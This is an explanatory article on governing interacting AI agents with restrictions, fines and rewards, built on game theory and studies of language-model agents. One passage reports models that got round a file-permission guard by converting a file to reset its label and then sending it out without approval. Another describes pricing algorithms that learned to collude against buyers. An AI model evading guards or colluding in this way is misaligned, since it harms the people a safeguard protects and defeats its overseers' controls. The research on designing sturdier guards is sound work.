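# Governing interacting AI agents by restricting their actions and rewarding cooperation

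## What it means to govern agents that pursue their own goals

An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Several agents that act in the same environment, such as pricing programs in one market or shopping assistants competing for the same concert tickets, form a multi-agent system. If their goals differ, each agent can choose sensibly and the group can still end up with a result they would all rather have avoided. A governor is a person, program or institution that sets rules for such a group without choosing the agents' actions for them. A stock exchange governs its traders in this sense, but a dispatcher who sends each taxi to its next customer is not a governor, because the dispatcher makes the drivers' choices for them.

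Most of the theory is older than today's AI. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and from work since the 1990s on rules for software agents. Much of the problem appears even in a game with two players and four possible payoffs.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two agents, A and B, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Each then receives a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that agent. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

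| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection is better for A either way, and because the game is symmetric, it is better for B too. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

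Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. If one agent switched to cooperation, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. No other outcome is an equilibrium. From mutual cooperation, either agent gains 2 by defecting, and where only one agent cooperates, that agent gains 1 by defecting. The equilibrium is a prediction of where self-interested agents will settle, and that outcome can be bad.

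The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) shows that the argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs, not on their exact values. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried such a game on two colleagues in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. The encyclopedia also gives a simpler example. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide separately whether to hand over the cap or keep it. Each does better by keeping it whatever the other does, because that means having two caps instead of one, or one instead of none. Trade between strangers has this structure whenever neither side can hold the other to the bargain.

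In a social dilemma, any number of agents would all be better off if everyone cooperated, but each gains by defecting. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-player version whose payoffs match those of a common pot. Each player can keep 1 unit or put it in the pot, which grows by half and is then shared equally among all three. A contributed unit therefore returns only half a unit to the player who contributed it. If everyone contributes, each ends with 1.5 units; if nobody does, each keeps 1; and a player who holds back while the other two contribute ends with 2.

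### Why clever agents do not reason their way out

Intelligent agents can easily notice the loss, but noticing it does not give them a reason to cooperate in a one-off game. Oesterle (2024), in *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, a doctoral thesis on governors of this kind, points out that cooperation needs either the prospect of punishment in later games or a way to agree on a course of action and then enforce it. A one-off game offers neither. Even an agent that understands the table perfectly scores 1 or 2 points less by cooperating, and its cooperation does not change what the other agent does.

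Some decision theorists reject that conclusion when the two agents are near-copies. Let *q* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3*q*, and defecting has one of *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, observe that AI agents may often meet others that run on the same underlying model, so this case is less unusual for them than for people. Opponents reply that an agent's choice does not influence its copy's, even if the two are correlated, so defecting gives the agent a higher payoff whatever the copy does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dispute remains open.

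A different proposal relies on transparency. Programs that can read each other's code could cooperate only with programs that would cooperate in return. This can work, but only because their code binds them. If an agent could drop its declared intention at the last moment, the other would have no reason to trust it. Their cooperation therefore depends on a means of commitment, which is one of Oesterle's two supports, and not on better reasoning about the original game.

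Agents whose choices are made by a large language model mostly behave as the textbook predicts. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four one-off dilemmas, and the models defected throughout, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports more mixed results from a public goods game in which players could also enforce norms. Conventional models cooperated about as well as people do, while reasoning models often failed to sustain cooperation. The two results do not directly conflict, because being able to enforce norms changes how much cooperation is worth. Neither result gives a governor reason to wait for more capable models to fix the problem.

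### Four points at which a governor can act

Oesterle describes the interaction as a loop. Each agent observes part of the environment's state and picks an action. Together, the actions move the environment into its next state and determine each agent's payoff. A governor can intervene at four points in this loop without changing the agents' inner workings.

When fishing crews share a lake, a governor can change what they observe by publishing or withholding an estimate of the fish stock. It can change what they earn by taxing each tonne landed or paying crews to stay ashore. Any payment, fine or privilege that changes what an action is worth is an incentive. The governor can also change what the crews may do, by closing the lake in the spawning season, and how the environment responds, for instance by restocking the lake after a heavy catch. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing the option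 to defect gives each agent a payoff of 3, and a large enough fine for defecting leads self-interested agents to choose the same outcome.

Oesterle considers the first and last of these somewhat artificial and of little practical use, and research has concentrated on payoffs and actions. That judgement looks too quick for observation. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, gave language-model agents a shared resource with a cap on what each could take. Showing agents the cap changed how much they requested, even though the cap stayed the same. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, suggest that the operator of a prediction market full of agents could also control what they observe, by delaying publication of their combined positions so that they do not simply follow the first movers.

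### A locked door and a fine for entering

Suppose the owner of a storeroom wants nobody in it at night. The owner could lock the door, or leave it open and charge anyone caught inside a fine of 50. The lock works the same way on everyone, however much they want to enter, while the fine depends on each person weighing the risk of paying it against what they would gain. Someone who would gain 30 from entering, and who sees an even chance of being caught, faces an expected fine of only 25 and goes in.

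The lock is a restriction, a rule that an agent cannot break because it makes the action unavailable. The fine enforces a sanctioned rule, which an agent can break at the risk of a penalty. Research on multi-agent systems has no settled terms for these two kinds of rule, but many writers call breakable rules "norms" and unbreakable ones "hard constraints" or "regimented norms".

Oesterle defines a restriction as a subset *R* of *A*, the set of all actions an agent could take. *R* contains the actions that remain open, and the agent must have zero probability of choosing any action outside it. The degree of restriction is the share of *A* that the governor has removed at a given moment. If an agent has ten possible actions and *R* contains seven of them, the degree of restriction is 30%.

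Fines and locks have different requirements. A fine works only if the governor can detect the act and the agent minds the penalty, so it won't deter an agent with no interest in money. Oesterle adds that agents must respond to payments in roughly comparable ways, and that the governor must have enough money, or enough power to punish, to keep going until behaviour changes. A lock needs none of this, but the agents' actions must pass through something the governor controls. On the open internet they often do not, which is one reason some of the researchers Oesterle cites prefer breakable rules for open systems. A lock also stops a person who has smelled smoke and wants to check the storeroom, whereas under a fine that person could enter and explain later.

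With language-model agents, a third arrangement is common, in which the operator writes the rule into the agent's instructions but neither blocks nor penalizes violations. This can work well. Abdullah X compared written rules with software guards that stopped forbidden actions, in a workflow where one model decided how to route confidential files. The most effective written rule and the best guard both resulted in no violations. Under that rule the model never tried the forbidden route, whereas under the guard it did try and the guard stopped it. Counting only violations would miss this difference.

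### Rules that apply only under a condition

In that workflow, a file could leave the organisation only after approval. This rule is context-dependent, meaning it applies only while a stated condition holds. The condition may concern the environment, such as the size of a fish stock or the time of day, or an agent's record, as when a marketplace bars sellers with three unresolved complaints from listing new goods. Locks and fines can both depend on context. A door may lock at ten in the evening, and a parking fine may apply only on market days.

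In Oesterle's notation, the governor has a function *ρ* that takes the state *s* of the environment and returns the set of permitted actions, *R* = *ρ*(*s*). The rule is unconditional if *ρ* returns the same set in every state, and context-dependent if the set varies with *s*.

A rule can depend on context without changing over time. "No fishing while the stock is below 1,000 tonnes" can stay the same for decades while the lake opens and closes to fishing. In early proposals for software agents, such as the "social laws" of Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, a designer wrote the rules in advance and kept them fixed. A governor that revises the threshold after watching the boats is also learning.

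Conditions also create a weakness that a plain prohibition lacks, because the governor has to check whether the condition holds. Abdullah X tested one guard that checked a file's current permission label. Ordinary file conversions could reset that label, and some models converted the file and then sent it out without approval. A second guard, which checked the file's original permission and any genuine approval given since, let nothing through.

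### The governor's objective is a choice

The governor's objective is the measure of group outcomes that the governor tries to raise. Oesterle stresses that this objective can depend on the agents' own goals, include other considerations, or have nothing to do with those goals.

The most common choice is the agents' total payoff, which economists call social welfare. In the table above, the total is 6 when both agents cooperate, 5 when one defects and 2 when both defect. If the payoff for defecting alone were 7 instead of 5, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the highest total would be 7, when one agent exploits the other. A governor that maximized only the total would aim for that outcome, while one that prioritized the worse-off agent would still aim for mutual cooperation.

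The same payoffs can describe two competing shops, where "cooperate" means keeping prices high. A governor that acts for the shops wants both to cooperate, while one that acts for their customers wants both to defect. Competition law exists to protect mutual defection in this case, even though the same equilibrium looked like a failure earlier.

A governor may also care mainly about avoiding certain states, such as the collapse of a fish stock or the leak of a confidential file to a rival firm, whatever the effect on total payoff. Maximum cooperation is not always the right target either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a common pasture, which overgrazing ruins. If every herdsman cooperates by keeping his cow at home, the pasture is preserved but no cow grazes on it.

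A governor often does not know the agents' payoffs. Oesterle argues that it then cannot maximise their total payoff by dictating what each agent should do, and has to leave the agents room to act on what they know. Oesterle therefore prefers the rule that intervenes least, other things being equal.

### Agents with different owners

In many multi-agent AI products, the agents share a goal, so these questions do not fully arise. One company might, for example, run a planning agent, a coding agent and a reviewing agent on the same project. Lee and colleagues reserve the term "agent society" for large populations of autonomous agents that each pursue their own or their user's interests under common rules. They think no existing system fully fits that description, though some partly do. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a large population of agents already posts, comments and votes,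 but outsiders can hardly tell how much human users are steering them. Commerce is a more everyday reason to expect such populations, because if people send agents to compare prices, negotiate and buy, the agents on either side of a sale will act for different owners.

Hammond and colleagues point out that making each agent faithful to its owner does not remove the difficulty, because the owners' interests may diverge. Two loyal agents can play the prisoner's dilemma on behalf of two people and leave both worse off than if the agents had cooperated. Yet Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation. Public testing had changed little by April 2026, when Tewolde and colleagues found that only two of the hundreds of benchmarks on the leaderboards they checked concerned multi-agent systems. Their count excludes companies' private tests.

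Hammond and colleagues sort what can go wrong into three failures, according to what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

**Miscoordination** is failure among agents that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. Together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experimenters deliberately chose conflicting conventions, so these figures don't measure how often such clashes would occur on real roads. This kind of failure is comparatively easy to govern, because either convention works and no driver gains by breaking the one in force.

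Hammond and colleagues use **conflict** broadly, to mean any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be better for some without being worse for others, such as mutual defection. They cite a 2024 test in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Those models are now old, but Hammond and colleagues expect greater capability to help mainly with miscoordination. It may make outcomes worse in conflict, where the agents' own incentives cause the trouble.

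**Collusion** is cooperation among some agents that harms people outside the group, such as buyers. Hammond and colleagues report that German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors. Programs can arrive at such prices without being instructed to collude, by learning that high prices are more profitable. A governor that increased cooperation among the sellers would make drivers worse off.

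## Game theory of restricting actions

An early theory of restrictions came out of a practical problem with robots. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a plan to put about 100 mobile robots in a building at Stanford University, individually programmed by members of the department. No programmer could foresee every encounter, and robots that had to negotiate each time they met might do little else. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed that all the robots follow a few rules fixed in advance, such as keeping to the right of a path, and called a set of such rules a social law.

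Formally, a social law is a set of pairs (*a*, *φ*), where *a* is an action and *φ* is a condition that is true or false in each state. Each pair forbids *a* whenever *φ* is true. For example, the pair (fish, stock below 1,000 tonnes) bans fishing while the stock is below 1,000 tonnes. Each action appears in at most one pair, so that pair's condition has to cover every state in which the law forbids the action.

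A law that restricts agents' actions makes the remaining actions more reliable. A car that turns left at a junction may complete the turn or hit another car. If the law keeps oncoming cars out of the junction at that moment, only the completed turn is possible. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, the possible results of an action therefore depend on both the current state and the law in force. A stricter law can rule out more results, but it also leaves the agent fewer actions to plan with.

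To judge whether a law strikes the right balance, the designer chooses focal states, the situations that agents may need to move between. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent in the first has a lawful plan that is certain to take it to the second, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A ban on all movement prevents every collision, but it is not useful because robots cannot move between focal states. The definition does not require knowing the other agents' goals. It also does not account for payoffs, so a useful law may still be slow or wasteful.

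### Traffic laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz design traffic laws for robots on a grid of *n* × *n* cells, where two robots collide if they occupy the same cell. Their first law is for robots that cannot sense each other. Every robot must keep moving along one fixed loop that snakes through the whole grid, right along one row and left along the next. All the robots advance one cell per time step, so none catches up with another, and each eventually passes through every cell. But on a 100 × 100 grid, a robot that needs to reach the cell just behind it has to make 9,999 moves.

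The second law assumes that robots can see the neighbouring cells. It covers the grid with one-way main roads whose directions alternate. Whichever robot reaches a junction first goes first. Inside the blocks between the roads, robots follow a prescribed path and sometimes have to wait. If a robot alone on the grid could reach its destination in *t* steps, this law guarantees arrival in about *t* + 2*n*, provided that the grid is large and has few robots for its size. For a destination *n* steps away, that is about three times as long as the trip would take alone. The robot spends much of the extra time waiting and can switch off its motor while it does, so a long trip uses hardly any extra energy.

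Both laws are useful in the formal sense. The first dictates every move, while the second lets a robot with several errands choose its next destination and route. The difference comes from the information available to the robots, because a rule can depend on whether a neighbouring cell is free only if the robots can tell.

### Why useful laws are hard to find

People wrote these traffic laws by hand. Shoham and Tennenholtz also asked whether a computer could find a useful law from a description of the agents and their focal states. They proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but no known method finds a solution quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

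Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a law is hard by turning a standard hard puzzle into the problem of finding a law. The puzzle is to make every statement in a list true, where each statement has the form "*x* or *y* or not *z*". Each statement becomes a step that an agent has to take. The agent can take the step with an action named *x*, for example, but that action works only if the law forbids the action named "not *x*". Choosing what to forbid is then the same as choosing which of *x*, *y* and *z* are true. A law that lets the agent complete every step solves the puzzle, so a fast method for finding laws would also solve the puzzle quickly.

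Whether forbidding one action helps can depend on what else the law forbids, so a designer cannot always choose the rules one at a time. The problem becomes manageable when the agents have a simpler structure. If a robot's state splits into a few separate parts, such as position, heading and arm, and only a few rules bear on each part, a computer can find a useful law in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of states. The designer also has to solve the problem only once, before the agents start, so the computation can take a long time. This helps less if the agents or their environment keep changing.

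### Dropping prohibitions that do no work

A system may have several useful laws, some of which forbid more than necessary. In *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) call a useful law minimal if no other useful law forbids only part of what it forbids. Removing one or more prohibitions from a minimal law would let agents collide or leave some agent unable to reach a goal.

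Their example is a ring of stations on an assembly line. At each step a vehicle can move clockwise, move anticlockwise or stay where it is. A law that makes every vehicle move clockwise all the time is useful, since nobody collides and everyone gets everywhere. It also forbids two of the three actions at every moment, a degree of restriction of 67%. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz replace it with two conditional rules:

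- A vehicle may not stay put if another vehicle is in the station directly behind it, on the anticlockwise side.
- A vehicle may move anticlockwise only if the two stations behind it are both free.

Under the new law, a vehicle with no other vehicle close behind can take any of the three actions. If another vehicle is two stations behind, the vehicle in front loses only the anticlockwise move, and if another is directly behind, the one in front must move clockwise. On a ring of ten stations, a vehicle that needs to reach the station just behind it can often do so in one step instead of nine. The worst case hasn't improved, because a vehicle with others close behind may still have to go all the way round. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that the new law is minimal, so relaxing it further would require a new prohibition elsewhere.

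A minimal law need not have the fewest possible prohibitions or divide them evenly among the agents. Suppose two robots collide only if both use a doorway at noon, and neither needs it then. Barring only the first robot at noon is a minimal law, and so is barring only the second. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz note that a designer choosing between several minimal laws needs another criterion.

Minimal laws are also hard to compute. The obvious method starts from a strict law and tries dropping one prohibition at a time. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that even one such step is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Before dropping a prohibition, the designer must check that every agent would still have a plan that works without the agent knowing what the others will do.

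### From obedient robots to self-interested agents

All of this assumes that agents obey the laws. In the mathematical model, agents cannot take a forbidden action, but in the building at Stanford, obedience would have depended on the programmers' goodwill. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how a few agents that broke the laws would affect such a society. Tennenholtz (1998) added that when different people design the agents, following some laws may be irrational.

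One answer is to keep the law binding and let agents pursue their own interests within it. In *On social constraints for rational agents*, Tennenholtz (1999) studied rational agents that obey the laws a system's designer imposes. The designer then has more difficulty predicting the outcome. The law must do more than leave a good outcome possible, because the agents will choose whichever permitted actions benefit them most.

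Oesterle generalizes this idea with a function *ρ* that maps each state to a set of permitted actions. Any social law can be written this way, with *ρ*(*s*) containing every action whose condition *φ* is false in state *s*. Each agent learns its permitted set before it acts and chooses from it based on what it observes. A separate function assigns each state a number that represents the governor's objective. Shoham and Tennenholtz required that agents be able to reach their goals, whereas Oesterle looks for the restriction that maximizes this number once the agents have adapted.

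In one version of the model, *ρ* also takes the agent's own observation as an input. At a traffic light, for example, the rule is the same for every driver, but drivers who see red and drivers who see green have different permitted actions at the same moment.

### Braess's paradox

The action to remove is obvious in the prisoner's dilemma, but it may not be in a road network, as the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968. In a standard version of his example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either North or South. Two of the roads are narrow, and the travel time in minutes on each is the number of drivers on it divided by 100. The other two are wide and always take 45 minutes each.

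| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Start to North | drivers ÷ 100 |
| North to End | 45 |
| Start to South | 45 |
| South to End | drivers ÷ 100 |

When half the drivers take each route, every trip lasts 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody gains by switching.

Now suppose a shortcut opens from North to South that takes no time. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so it is always faster than a wide one. Every driver therefore goes from Start to North, takes the shortcut and continues from South to End. The trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who goes back to one of the old routes needs 40 + 45 = 85, so nobody does. Closing the shortcut saves every driver 15 minutes, even though each driver would choose to use it given the routes the others take.

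Closing the shortcut works because it changes the equilibrium. The drivers could already have reached their best possible arrangement with the shortcut open, and no restriction can add a better one.

The price of anarchy is the ratio of total travel time when drivers choose selfishly to the lowest possible total. Oesterle cites a 2002 theorem by Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos that this ratio is at most 4/3 in any network where the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic, plus perhaps a constant. In such networks, selfish routing adds at most a third to the lowest possible travel time, so closing roads can cut travel time by at most a quarter. The example above reaches this limit with 4,500 drivers, who take 90 minutes with the shortcut and 67.5 without it.

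The bound limits what a governor could gain, but closing roads may achieve none of that gain. Suppose there are two parallel roads. One always takes an hour, and the other takes an hour if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. Selfish drivers all take the second road and need an hour. An even split would bring the average down to 45 minutes, so the loss is again the full 4/3. But if either road is closed, everyone still needs an hour. If delays rise more steeply than linearly, the loss from selfish routing has no fixed upper limit.

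Finding the right roads to close can also be very difficult. Oesterle reports Roughgarden's result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for networks with *n* junctions can guarantee travel times within a factor smaller than *n*/2 of what the best closures would achieve. This limit applies to the worst case with general delays. With linear delays, leaving every road open gives travel times within a factor of 4/3 of the optimum.

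Which roads to close can also depend on who is travelling. Oesterle joins two Braess networks so that they share roads. Closing one road cuts the first group of drivers' trip from 17 time units to 15, but the same closure lengthens the second group's trip from 25 to 26 when they make up the traffic. The second group does best, at 24, with two roads closed, but those closures would lengthen the first group's trip to 18. A fixed closure can therefore lengthen trips when demand shifts, and a rule that adapts closures to the traffic does better.

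### A cap on output

Restrictions look harmless in Braess's paradox because every driver gains and nobody else is involved. The next example has the same mathematical structure, but it doesn't count everyone affected.

In a Cournot game, named after the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, firms decide how much to produce and the total determines the price. Oesterle uses two firms that make the same good at a cost of 12 per unit. If they produce *q*₁ and *q*₂ units, the price is 120 − *q*₁ − *q*₂. The first firm's profit is its output times its margin:

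*q*₁ × (108 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)

For any given *q*₂, the first firm's profit is highest when *q*₁ = 54 − *q*₂/2. The same holds for the second firm with the roles reversed, and both conditions are met only when each firm produces 36. The price is then 48, and each firm earns 36 × 36 = 1,296.

Suppose a governor caps each firm's output at 27 units. If one firm makes 27, the other would like to make 40.5, but the cap prevents it. So both make 27, the price rises to 66, and each firm earns 27 × 54 = 1,458. As in Braess's paradox, removing some of the agents' options leaves them all better off. The cap succeeds if the governor's objective is to increase the agents' total payoff, the measure Oesterle uses here.

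Buyers appear in this model only through the price. Their gain, called consumer surplus, is the most they would have paid for the units they buy minus what they pay. With this price formula, it equals half the square of total output.

| | No cap | Cap of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 72 | 54 |
| Price | 48 | 66 |
| Profit of both firms | 2,592 | 2,916 |
| Consumer surplus | 2,592 | 1,458 |
| Total surplus | 5,184 | 4,374 |

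The firms gain 324 and the buyers lose 1,134, so total surplus falls by 810, or about 16%. A monopolist would also choose a total output of 54, so the cap is in effect a cartel quota that the governor enforces. Real cartels struggle to keep output down because each member gains by secretly producing more than its share. A binding restriction prevents this, so it sustains collusion more reliably than any agreement the two firms could make between themselves.

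A governor whose objective included the buyers' payoffs could set a floor on output instead of a cap. If each firm had to make at least 54 units, both would make exactly 54, the price would fall to the unit cost of 12, and total surplus would rise to 5,832. The firms would earn no profit, so in practice they might leave the market. As with the two competing shops, the choice between floor and cap depends on whose payoffs the governor's objective includes.

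### Restrictions for each agent and restrictions for all

If the governor can restrict each agent separately, it can pick the outcome it likes best and leave each agent only the action that outcome requires. The agents then have no choices to make, so the governor doesn't need to predict an equilibrium. Its task becomes an ordinary optimization problem with a single decision-maker.

Oesterle therefore concentrates on uniform restrictions, which leave every agent the same set of actions. He shows the drawback in a version of Braess's paradox with two drivers and three routes, *a*, *b* and *c*, where *b* uses the shortcut. Without restrictions, both drivers choose *b* and get a payoff of 1 each. If *b* is banned for both, one takes *a* and the other *c*, and each gets 2, for a total of 4. The highest possible total is 5, when only one driver takes the shortcut. The governor could enforce this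 outcome with individual restrictions, but not with a uniform one.

The network with 4,000 drivers has the same gap, but it is small. Average travel time is lowest, at about 64.7 minutes, when 500 drivers use the shortcut and the rest split evenly between the old routes. With the shortcut closed, the average is 65 minutes. To reach the lower average, a governor would have to issue 500 permits for the shortcut. Permit holders would drive for 45 minutes and everyone else for 67.5, and few people would accept that inequality to save an average of about 20 seconds.

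Oesterle's main argument for uniform restrictions is that they are fair, since all agents have the same options. Uniform restrictions are also the only kind the governor can use when it cannot tell the agents apart, and they spare it from searching for a separate set of permitted actions for every agent.

However, applying the same rule to every agent protects their freedom only in games without a changing state. Shoham and Tennenholtz designed a law that moves robots along a snaking loop. The law is the same for all robots, but it leaves each one a single move because the permitted move depends on the robot's position. A rule with conditions detailed enough to single out individual agents can fix each agent's action while formally treating them all alike.

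### A ban can remove the wrong equilibrium

A governor that imposes a uniform restriction has to predict which actions the agents will settle on after the ban. A small game from Oesterle's thesis shows how this can go wrong. Each agent chooses *a*, *b* or *c*, and the first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff.

| | *c* | *b* | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***c*** | 4, 4 | 6, 3 | 0, 0 |
| ***b*** | 3, 6 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
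| ***a*** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents play *c*, they get 4 each, and neither gains by switching. Their total of 8 is close to the maximum of 9, which requires one agent to play *b* and the other *c*. If a governor bans *c* to move the agents towards *b*, the maximum becomes unreachable, and the best remaining equilibrium is for both to play *b*, for a total of 4.

Both playing *a* is an equilibrium in this game, although Oesterle treats both playing *c* as the only one and concludes that no ban can help. If both play *a*, each gets 1, and an agent that switches alone gets 0. Agents that start there will stay there, with a total of 2. Banning *a*, which looks irrelevant to anyone who considers only the good equilibrium, helps by leaving both playing *c* as the only equilibrium in which each agent settles on a single action.

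### How AROGU searches for the best restriction

A governor can try every possible ban when there are only three actions, but the number of possible bans is infinite when an action is a quantity, such as a firm's output. Oesterle and Guni Sharon developed an algorithm for this case called AROGU, short for Action-Space Restrictor for Optimal Governance Utility. It applies to games that agents play once, where each picks a number from the same bounded range and the governor must give all of them the same permitted set. That set can consist of several separate intervals, so the governor can ban values in the middle of the range as well as impose a cap.

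AROGU evaluates a restriction by its worst equilibrium, the one with the lowest value for the governor's objective, because a governor can choose the set of permitted actions but not which of several equilibria the agents reach. The algorithm finds the worst equilibrium by calling an oracle, a procedure that takes a permitted set and returns the worst equilibrium under it. AROGU takes the oracle's answers as given.

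One observation keeps the search manageable. If a ban touches none of the actions that agents use in an equilibrium, that equilibrium survives. No agent gained by switching when it had more alternatives, so none gains by switching when it has fewer. A restriction can therefore improve on the current worst equilibrium only if it removes at least one action that agents use there. AROGU ignores all other restrictions and proceeds as follows:

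1. Start with the full range of actions. Call the oracle, record the value of the worst equilibrium as the best so far, and put the full range in a queue.
2. Take the next permitted set from the queue and list the actions that agents use in its worst equilibrium.
3. For each of those actions, make a new permitted set by cutting out a small interval around it. The width of the cut is a setting of the algorithm.
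4. Discard any new set that is empty or that has come up before. Put the others in the queue, and call the oracle for each.
5. If a new set's worst equilibrium is better than the best so far, record that set as the new best.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty, then return the best set.

In the Cournot game, the first oracle call returns 36 units for each firm, so AROGU cuts a small hole around 36 in the allowed quantities. In the next equilibrium, one firm produces at the lower edge of the hole and the other at the upper edge. The algorithm then widens the hole by trying cuts at either edge. Once the hole extends more than twice as far above 36 as below it, both firms produce at the lower edge. With a hole from 32 to 46, for example, each makes 32 units and earns 1,408. Further cuts bring the lower edge down to 27, where joint profit is highest.

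Oesterle's optimal restriction is less restrictive than a cap. It forbids only outputs between 27 and 54, a quarter of the range from 0 to 108, while a cap of 27 forbids three quarters. Firms may still produce 60 units, but they have no reason to. A firm whose rival makes 27 earns 1,458 whether it makes 27 or 54, so if the forbidden range stops exactly at 54, one firm making 54 and the other 27 is also an equilibrium. Their joint profit there is only 2,187, less than with no restriction. Oesterle calls 27 each the unique equilibrium, which is true only if the forbidden range extends slightly beyond 54.

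Oesterle proves that AROGU finds an optimal restriction if the cuts are narrow enough, the oracle is correct and every permitted set leaves the game with at least one equilibrium. The third condition can fail because some games have no equilibrium in which each agent plays a single action. He therefore also tested the algorithm on two families of games where he could work out the right answer by hand.

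In 191 Cournot games with markets of different sizes, AROGU raised the firms' joint profit in the worst equilibrium by about 12.5% and forbade about 25% of the range of actions, as the theory predicts. The proven upper bound on the number of oracle calls grows exponentially with the size of the range, but in these games the number grew only with the square of the size. That is still a lot of computation for a simple market. Oesterle's fitted curve implies about 98,000 calls for the example where the price is 120 minus output.

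The other family was a continuous version of Braess's paradox, in which two agents each decide what share of their traffic to send over the shortcut. AROGU again came close to the theoretical optimum, but the restrictions were sometimes drastic. By Oesterle's formulas, the largest gain in total payoff is from 32 to 34, or about 6%, and it occurs where the best restriction forbids practically everything except staying off the shortcut. AROGU's objective includes only the outcome, so it does not weigh this gain against the agents' loss of nearly all their freedom of choice.

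These tests show that the search works on games with two agents and simple payoff formulas. They provide little evidence about larger systems, where the oracle becomes the obstacle because computing an equilibrium is hard in general. The oracle also has to know every agent's payoff function, so AROGU lacks one of the advantages Oesterle claims for restrictions, which is that a governor can work without that knowledge. His other algorithms drop the oracle and learn which actions to forbid by watching what the agents do, but they don't guarantee an optimal result.

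## Game theory of rewards and penalties

A governor that cannot block agents' actions can still change their incentives by penalizing some actions and rewarding others. The right size for these penalties and rewards depends on what the agents want and how much the governor can see.

### How large a fine has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates, and 1 if the other defects. A fine for defecting therefore makes cooperation the better choice in both cases if it exceeds 2. With a fine of 3, the table becomes:

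| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Both agents cooperate and get 3 each, and the governor collects nothing.

A fine between 1 and 2 deters an agent from defecting against a defector, but not against a cooperator. If the fine is 1.5, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3.5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, while an agent facing a defector gets −0.5 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The agents can then settle into an equilibrium where one cooperates and the other defects. If the fine counts as revenue, the total rises from 2 to 5, but the cooperator is worse off than it was under mutual defection before the fine.

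The governor may also fail to notice a defection. If it catches a defector with probability *p*, a fine of *F* costs the defector *pF* on average, so *F* must exceed 2/*p*. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine has to be above 8.

A governor can inspect less often if it sets larger fines. If it catches one defection in a hundred, it needs a fine above 200 to deter a defection that gains the agent 2. But such a fine deters only an agent that can pay it and that minds a 1% chance of losing 200 as much as a certain loss of 2. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that AI agents may also lack the stable reputation that long-term cooperation needs, because people can start and end them at will. An owner could also shut down an agent that owes 200 and start another, so the governor has to be able to collect the fine from the owner.

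### Paying for cooperation

A reward of more than 2 for cooperating has the same effect on behaviour as a fine of more than 2 for defecting. With a reward of 3, an agent gets 6 instead of 5 by cooperating with a cooperator, and 3 instead of 1 by cooperating with a defector. These differences of 1 and 2 are the same as in the table above.

With a reward, the governor pays 6 per round for as long as both agents cooperate, or 600 over 100 rounds, whereas a fine costs it only the inspections if everyone obeys the rule. In general, fines and rewards both cost little when few agents do the acts that trigger them. Rewards are therefore better suited to rare acts, such as reporting a leak, than to everyday cooperation.

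The agents can also fund the reward themselves. Tewolde and colleagues include contracts in which players commit to share what they gain from another player's cooperation. Suppose A and B each commit to paying the other 2.5 if the other cooperates. When both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each keeps 3. An agent that defects alone gets 5 but pays 2.5, so it ends up with 2.5 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. An agent that cooperates with a defector receives 2.5, which is more than the 1 it would get by defecting too. Cooperation is therefore the better choice whatever the other agent does. Something still has to enforce the payments. Tewolde and colleagues also note that some contracts of this kind divide the gains unequally.

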